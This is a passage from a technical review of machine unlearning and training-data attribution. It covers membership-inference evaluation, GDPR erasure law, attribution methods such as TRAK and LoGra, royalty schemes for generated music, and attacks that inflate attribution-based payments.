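Next they deleted people from only one racial group, removing up to 20% of the dataset from the majority or 10% from the minority. The method's results again tracked those of fair retraining. On Adult, where the minority makes up about a tenth of the data, deleting 10% removed nearly the whole group, and the fairness of both methods became erratic. No unlearning algorithm can fix that, because the data needed to measure fairness are gone.

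Fair unlearning was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining. On the Adult dataset, it took 8.8 seconds to delete 5% of the data and retraining took 36.8 seconds, not counting about 6 seconds of preparation. A company that can retrain in 37 seconds has little need for a faster method. The savings would matter for large neural networks, but the proofs do not cover those.

The researchers relied on the theorem to guarantee erasure and did not test whether traces of the deleted data remained. That is reasonable for logistic regression, where the theorem applies, but erasure from a neural network would have to be tested.

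### How an attack can measure deletion

The usual check is a membership inference attack, a test that guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so high confidence is a clue. An evaluator runs the attack on deleted examples and on others the model has never seen. If the attack can't distinguish the two groups, the deletion seems to have worked.

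In *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, a paper for the main NeurIPS conference, Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) showed that the raw results of attacks can mislead. In one experiment, full retraining ranked only fifth out of eight methods. The gaps were small, but no method should beat retraining, because a retrained model has not been trained on the deleted data. An attack can mistake some images for training data even if the model never trained on them. If more of those images happen to be in the deleted set, even a perfect deletion looks incomplete.

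Their solution borrows from cryptography, where researchers define security through a game against an adversary. The game starts with a random split of the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, the last two equal in size. The company trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies its unlearning method to the forget set. The adversary receives the resulting model and examples drawn entirely from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set they came from.

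The adversary's advantage is

|Pr(guess "forget" when the examples come from the forget set) − Pr(guess "forget" when they come from the test set)|

with both probabilities averaged over all possible splits. The score for the unlearning method is

Quality = 1 − the largest advantage of any adversary

Averaging over every split is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues use two. Their SWAP test runs the game once, swaps the forget and test sets, and runs it again. It then averages the two signed differences and takes the absolute value of that average.

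An example with two photographs, A and B, shows why this works. Suppose an attack on the retrained model always labels A "forget" and B "test". When A is the forgotten photo, both labels are correct and the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. After the exchange, B is the forgotten photo. The retrained model is unchanged because it trained on neither photo, so the attack gives the same labels and the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. The average is 0 and Quality is 1, as it should be for retraining.

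A poor unlearning method might leave enough of a trace for the attack to label B "forget" when B is the forgotten photo. The difference is still 1 in the first round, but in the second it is 1 − 1 = 0. The average is ½, and Quality is also ½. The attack's bias toward A cancels out in the average, so the remaining ½ comes from the trace.

Two unrelated random splits would not work, because some examples could be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An adversary could then memorize which are which and win without looking at the model.

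### What the scores mean

Tu and colleagues tested the measure mainly on ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They unlearned 10% of the training data and used four existing attacks. The table gives results for ordinary training. The raw score is one minus the attack's AUC, a standard measure of how well it separates the two sets, so 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. A higher Quality is better.

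| Method | Raw score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.488 | 0.993 |
| SSD (weakens the parameters most important to the deleted data) | 0.244 | 0.888 |
| Fisher forgetting (adds targeted noise) | 0.325 | 0.709 |
| SalUn (changes only the most relevant parameters) | 0.268 | 0.689 |
| Negative gradient (reverses training on the deleted data) | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| No unlearning | 0.380 | 0.587 |
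| Retraining the final layer | 0.248 | 0.576 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.247 | 0.574 |

Leaving the model unchanged gets a better raw score than all six approximate methods. SSD scores well above the others on Quality, which Tu and colleagues take as a good sign because SSD was the newest. That is weak evidence, and the proof that retraining always gets a perfect Quality score is a better argument for the metric.

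Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.587, which is too high for a model from which nothing has been removed. Quality is defined by the best possible adversary, but Tu and colleagues had only four attacks, each of which judges one example at a time. A high score therefore means that these attacks failed, and a stronger one might succeed. The ranking of methods was mostly stable across datasets and larger models, but Fisher forgetting, for example, dropped from second among the approximate methods on CIFAR-10 to fourth on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

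Tu and colleagues also connected Quality to the kind of guarantee that fair unlearning offers. A method with that guarantee must have

Quality ≥ 4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1

The minimum score guaranteed by the theorem is about 0.90 at ε = 0.1 and reaches zero near ε = 1.1. The main experiments on this used ε values of 50 and above, where the theorem guarantees nothing, although scores did rise as ε fell. A smaller test was more relevant because its ε values were below 1.1. For a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, the measured advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003 as ε fell from 0.8 to 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining.

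The SWAP test also needs at least two trained models, so it takes more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. It makes sense for choosing a method in small experiments. The test cannot certify that a company has removed a particular customer's data from the model it uses, and an average over many deletions can hide one person whose record still leaks.

Even perfect retraining does not protect everyone's privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes tasks where an attacker who controls a few participants can use deletion requests to reconstruct nearly all the training data, including data from people who never requested deletion. The quality metric cannot detect this problem because it treats retraining as ideal.

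### Whether the law requires changing the model

All of this research assumes that the right to be forgotten extends to trained models, but lawyers disagree about whether it does. A report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says that erasure involves deleting both the personal data used in training and their influence on the model. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a company can usually leave the model unchanged and exclude the record from future training, but acknowledges that regulators have not tested this position in enforcement.

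*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) takes a position between these, arguing that anonymizing personal data satisfies the right, so a company need not remove all of the data's influence. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* points out that approximate unlearning may not be enough either if the law demands complete and permanent erasure.

Much depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Ireland's regulator put that question to the European Data Protection Board, which answered in an opinion (EDPB, 2024). According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators should consider, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract the data. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that regulators can also order a company that trained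 a model unlawfully to erase a dataset or retrain the model. Such orders are penalties for breaking the law, so they do not mean that every valid erasure request requires retraining.

The case-by-case approach seems right, but it creates a problem for fair unlearning. The proofs hold for models like logistic regression, and a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, trained on tens of thousands of people, is among the models least likely to contain anyone's personal data. The SWAP test may be more useful legally, since evidence that attacks fail could help a company argue that its model is anonymous. But guessing that someone was in the training data is different from extracting their data, so a regulator would need evidence on both.

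Many failures to honor the right to be forgotten are more basic. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) counted 205 violations that regulators penalized in the GDPR's first five years. They attribute 41% of these to wrong decisions about whether a request was valid. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, could not find all the photographs of a person who asked for deletion.

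### Unlearning in large language models

Large language models can memorize passages of text, so the legal case for changing them is stronger, but the methods are less reliable. The corrected update requires a Hessian that is too large to compute, and its proof assumes a loss with a single minimum. Deciding what the company should delete is also harder. A person's bank record is one row in a table, but facts about them may be spread across thousands of web pages that other people wrote.

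Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts can survive unlearning because a model can infer them from related information. For instance, if a developer removes the sentence giving someone's employer, the model may still infer the employer from the person's colleagues and office address. Wei and colleagues therefore test networks of connected facts, along with the model's confidence in each, rather than only the deleted fact. A membership inference attack on the deleted sentence could miss the surviving knowledge.

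The May 2026 review *High-Dimensional Statistics* concludes that the accuracy of most unlearning methods and the fundamental limits of unlearning remain poorly understood. Developers who must remove a person's information from a large language model currently have no general method that is both affordable and provably complete. Filtering the model's answers can keep it from repeating the information, but does not remove the information from the model.

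## Tracing a model's output to its training data and paying for it

A developer that cannot remove a songwriter's work from a model might pay for it instead. To pay by contribution, the developer has to estimate each song's leave-one-out influence. Ma's group has worked on estimating this influence for larger models and on testing the estimates, and has proposed basing royalties on them.

### Compressing the gradients

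A model with 100 million parameters has a gradient of 100 million numbers for every training example. Many methods therefore compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers first. They multiply it by a matrix P of random numbers, so that each compressed number is a random mixture of all the originals. This is random projection. It loses detail but roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are, which is most of what the influence function needs. The Hessian shrinks too, and a computer can then invert it. The attribution score of training example i for a model output f becomes

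scoreᵢ = −(P∇f)ᵀ(PHPᵀ)⁻¹(Pgᵢ)

A positive score means that removing the example would lower f.

The best-known method of this kind is TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, with the compressed gradients as features, and averages the results from several separately trained models. For a model with 300 million weights and gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers, P, the random matrix that compresses the gradients, would take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

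In a standard layer of a network, the gradient is built from two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. LoGra, a later method, compresses each list separately. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, and compressing its gradient directly to 256 numbers requires a random matrix with about 151 million entries. Compressing each list to 16 numbers also gives 16 × 16 = 256 numbers, but the two matrices together have fewer than 25,000 entries.

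### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data, often halves, and record how strongly each model favors a chosen output. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded values, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

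Suppose songs A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The predicted totals are 7 for a model trained on A and B, 5 for A and C, and 1 for C and D. If the three retrained models rank in that order, the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if every score were a thousand times too large. An error like this is harmless for finding influential songs but could be a serious problem for calculating payments.

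Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) released *dattri*, a free software library for running and comparing attribution methods. The user specifies a trained model, its loss function and the output to explain, then chooses a method and supplies the data. The library returns a score for each pair of training example and output. Switching methods takes only a small change to the code.

The library covers four families of methods: influence functions, TracIn, representer point selection and TRAK. TracIn does not use the Hessian and adds up the similarity between gradients at several points in training. Representer point selection uses the network's last layer to write a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. Deng and colleagues left out methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, because they usually need too much retraining.

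The benchmark has six combinations of model and dataset, from a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters to a music generator with 13.3 million. It includes the retrained models needed for testing. For each of the two smallest models, 5,000 of these were trained with one example left out. Influence functions did well on the linear classifier. On a small neural network for the same digits, no method predicted the effect of leaving out one example well. On the larger image, music and text models, influence functions ran out of time or memory, and only TRAK, averaged over several models, had a linear datamodeling score clearly better than chance.

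### Reliability in larger models

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Ma wrote with 27 co-authors, organizes the field around three questions: which behavior to attribute, to which parts of the training data, and by what measure of influence. Anyone designing a royalty scheme has to answer all three. The scheme might trace a whole song or a ten-second clip, for example, and pay for individual recordings or for an artist's entire catalog.

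Attribution results also depend on technical settings. Influence functions for neural networks add a small constant to the Hessian so that it can be inverted. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising this constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score in one experiment. The best settings differed between datasets, and finding them by trial and error requires the retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose the constant without retraining, but it does not cover the other settings.

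Another error comes from assuming the wrong training procedure. Some newer methods trace an example's influence through each step of training, but their formulas assume plain gradient descent. Most large models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues reported that accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one test and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. With a higher learning rate, the correlation for Llama was only 0.28 even after the correction. These tests also removed an example from only a single training step, while a royalty scheme would need to estimate the effect of removing it from the whole of training.

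Retraining tests take too much computation for larger language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Ma helped to create, instead measures how useful attribution methods are in three tasks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method was best in every task, and simple alternatives sometimes did as well or better.

One task was choosing training data for a language model with a billion parameters. After the longer of two training runs, data chosen by gradient similarity gave an average test score of 50.3%, compared with 49.8% for random data. An ordinary classifier that picks out educational text reached 50.6% and added far less computation. Another task was finding toxic examples hidden in the training data. Attribution methods did much worse when the data also contained polite refusals of toxic requests, which they often mistook for the toxic examples.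 The refusals hardly affected specialized safety classifiers.

Attribution did better at tracing facts to their sources. Jiao and colleagues altered names in the training text so that methods could not succeed by matching words alone. With the smallest model, Pythia-1B, the best attribution method found 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results. A method that compares the model's internal representations of texts found 38%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two approaches tied at 63%.

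### A royalty for generated music

The working paper *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, greatly expanded in 2025) proposed paying musicians whenever people use music that their work helped to generate. The proposal is based on YouTube's Content ID, which detects songs in uploaded videos and directs revenue to the rights holders. A music generation service would pool its income from subscriptions, advertisements and licenses. It would then calculate how much each training piece contributed to each generated piece, multiply this by how much people used the generated piece, and divide the pool accordingly.

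The contribution of training piece m to generated piece y is

I(m, y) = log P(y) − log P₋ₘ(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the model generates y, and P₋ₘ(y) is the same probability after retraining without m. These models generate music one event at a time, such as a note, and the log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its events. The contributions add up in the same way. If someone uses only a short clip of a generated song in a video, the platform can calculate royalties for that clip alone.

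Deng and colleagues estimated the contributions with TRAK and LoGra and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. They trained one model on 5,000 excerpts of piano performances from MAESTRO and another, with 124 million parameters, on 28,000 sequences from TheoryTab, a collection of melodies and chords from pop songs. LoGra's rank correlation with retraining was 0.354 on MAESTRO and 0.410 on TheoryTab, and TRAK's was 0.301 and 0.366. The correlation for random scores was near zero.

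### Songs that sound alike and songs that matter

Copyright disputes often depend on whether two works sound alike, so Deng and colleagues tested three computer measures of musical similarity on TheoryTab. The measures' correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.014, 0.016 and 0.068. The most influential training pieces tended to resemble the generated music, but so did some pieces with strongly negative scores. A royalty based on similarity would therefore also pay for these pieces, even though their presence in the training data made the generated music less likely.

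The researchers checked the computer measures against human hearing by having 15 college students each rate the similarity of 30 pairs of pieces. The ratings agreed well with one of the measures and showed the same pattern. The study was small and courts rely on expert musical analysis, so the ratings are weak evidence of what a court would find similar.

The researchers also looked for "hidden influencers", training pieces with high attribution scores that do not sound like the generated music. Retraining without them made the model significantly less likely to produce a generated piece, in a test that compared this with random removals. This is good evidence that similarity misses some important contributions. However, the test appears to involve only one generated piece, and the researchers did not test removing the most similar pieces, which would have been a more direct comparison.

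Deng and colleagues concluded from these results that regulators cannot rely on outside checks of whether a generated song sounds like a particular artist. They want rules to require "white-box" transparency, meaning access to the inside of the model. The argument is convincing for royalties based on influence, since nobody can calculate the gradients without the model. An auditor would also need the training data.

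The argument is weaker for copyright infringement. Deng and colleagues note that a US infringement case traditionally requires proof of both access to the original work and similarity to it. A high attribution score could help prove access, but the plaintiff would still have to show similarity, because a song might influence a model mainly through a common chord progression that nobody owns.

### Dividing the money

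Deng and colleagues simulated three ways of dividing the royalties from each generated piece among the K training pieces with the highest scores. The money can be split equally, in proportion to the scores, or by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Suppose a generated song earns $12 in royalties and its top three training pieces have scores of 5, 4 and 3. An equal split gives each piece $4, and a proportional split gives them $5, $4 and $3. A split by rank gives them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the money, or about $6.55, $3.27 and $2.18.

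The table shows these payments and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the TheoryTab simulation. The coefficient is 0 if every training piece earns the same and close to 1 if a few earn nearly everything.

| Rule | Payments for scores of 5, 4 and 3 | Gini, K = 1 | Gini, K = 10 | Gini, K = 100 | Gini, K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $4.00, $4.00, $4.00 | 0.983 | 0.864 | 0.466 | 0.262 |
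| Proportional | $5.00, $4.00, $3.00 | 0.983 | 0.876 | 0.513 | 0.311 |
| Rank-weighted | $6.55, $3.27, $2.18 | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.704 | 0.563 |

With K = 500, the top 1% of pieces received 2.6% of the money under the equal rule and 10.8% under the rank-weighted rule. Deng and colleagues think a platform could choose K and the rule to control how widely it spreads income.

A low Gini coefficient in this simulation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because random scores would give about 0.19 under the equal rule with K = 500, lower than any figure in the table. The simulation also treats each training piece as a separate earner, but a record company may own thousands of pieces.

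### Are the scores good enough to pay people?

A rank correlation of 0.41 is well above chance, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in rank, which is modest for deciding someone's income. It also describes large groups of songs, so it does not show that any individual payment would be right. Both models were small and worked with symbols for notes, while commercial services such as Suno generate finished audio.

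A harder test came from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, whose coauthors include Ma and three others from the royalty proposal. They considered contracts of the form

payment = fixed fee + ρ × attribution score × revenue

where ρ is the royalty rate. Noisy scores make royalties unpredictable, and most musicians would prefer a steady income. In their model, the rate that best balances this risk against rewarding real contributions is

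ρ = (informativeness of the score)/(aversion to risk)

limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. If the signal-to-noise ratio is s, it equals s/(1 + s).

Zhang and colleagues trained an audio generator on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalog each time. For the typical artist, s was about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the value they used most, the royalty rate would be about 2.4%, and nearly all the pay would come from the fixed fee. If s rose to 1, the rate would be 25%.

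At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. The methods delivered about 10% of the benefit that perfect attribution would bring, and reaching 50% would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. In a second experiment, with 100 TheoryTab artists and the methods from the royalty proposal, no artist had scores that were precise enough.

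The two methods in the audio experiment ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of about a thousand. A platform that chose between them on rank correlation alone could therefore end up with very different payments depending on which it picked. For six artists under one method and three under the other, scores also tended to fall as the true contribution rose.

These results may be too pessimistic for large record companies. No artist in the audio experiment had more than 50 tracks, and the effects of removing a catalog varied more for larger catalogs, which makes those effects easier to measure. Royalties might therefore become practical for the biggest rights holders first.

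However, better attribution might not be enough to justify royalties. In the basic version of the model, with a single platform, a fixed fee is always the most profitable contract, even if attribution is perfect, because the platform would have to compensate musicians for the risk that royalties add. Royalties would need some other justification, such as a policy of tying pay to contribution.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Sony and Ma's group, presents a small add-on to an image generator. It traces an image to the training data in milliseconds, faster than the generator can make one, and keeps most of the accuracy of the slower method it was trained to imitate.

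In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single technical solution could work, because creators, publishers, users and AI companies want different things. They propose that these groups negotiate what attribution should do in each field, then test whether it meets their goals. They note that blanket licenses could meet some financial goals without detailed attribution, although a writer trying to build a reputation would still need credit by name.

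### Manipulating the scores

When attribution scores determine pay, people have a reason to manipulate them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer that regularly buys new training data and pays a fixed amount for each of the most influential examples. A dishonest supplier could gain by subtly altering real data before submitting it. The supplier does not need to see the model's parameters, the other suppliers' data or the attribution scores, but the attack requires most of the training data to stay the same between rounds.

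Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on image classifiers and text generators. The first requires the supplier to know what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains the model. According to the abstract, this attack inflated pay by at least 200%. The second requires only the ability to query the previous version of the model, and it inflated pay by 185% to 643%. According to the introduction, however, pay rose to these percentages of its original level, so the smallest increase could mean that pay nearly doubled or nearly tripled.

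The available defenses deal with other kinds of cheating. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) values groups of data in a way that removes the benefit of splitting a collection among shell companies, but it leaves open the general problem of people copying others' valuable data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) addresses copying by treating duplicates and close variants as a single unit. Neither defense clearly stops the attacks that Wang and colleagues described, because a subtly altered original need not be a copy of anything.

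The problem also occurs when several participants train a model together without pooling their data. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), a single participant could raise its own score without making the model worse, and standard defenses did not detect this. Defenses designed for attribution are left to future research.

Contracts also cannot prevent every kind of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues proved that musicians who report their own scores can always gain by making the scores look steadier than they are, whatever the royalty rate. The platform should therefore calculate the scores itself. But a platform could also favor itself, for instance by choosing a method that produces low scores, so there is good reason to let an outside auditor inspect the calculation.
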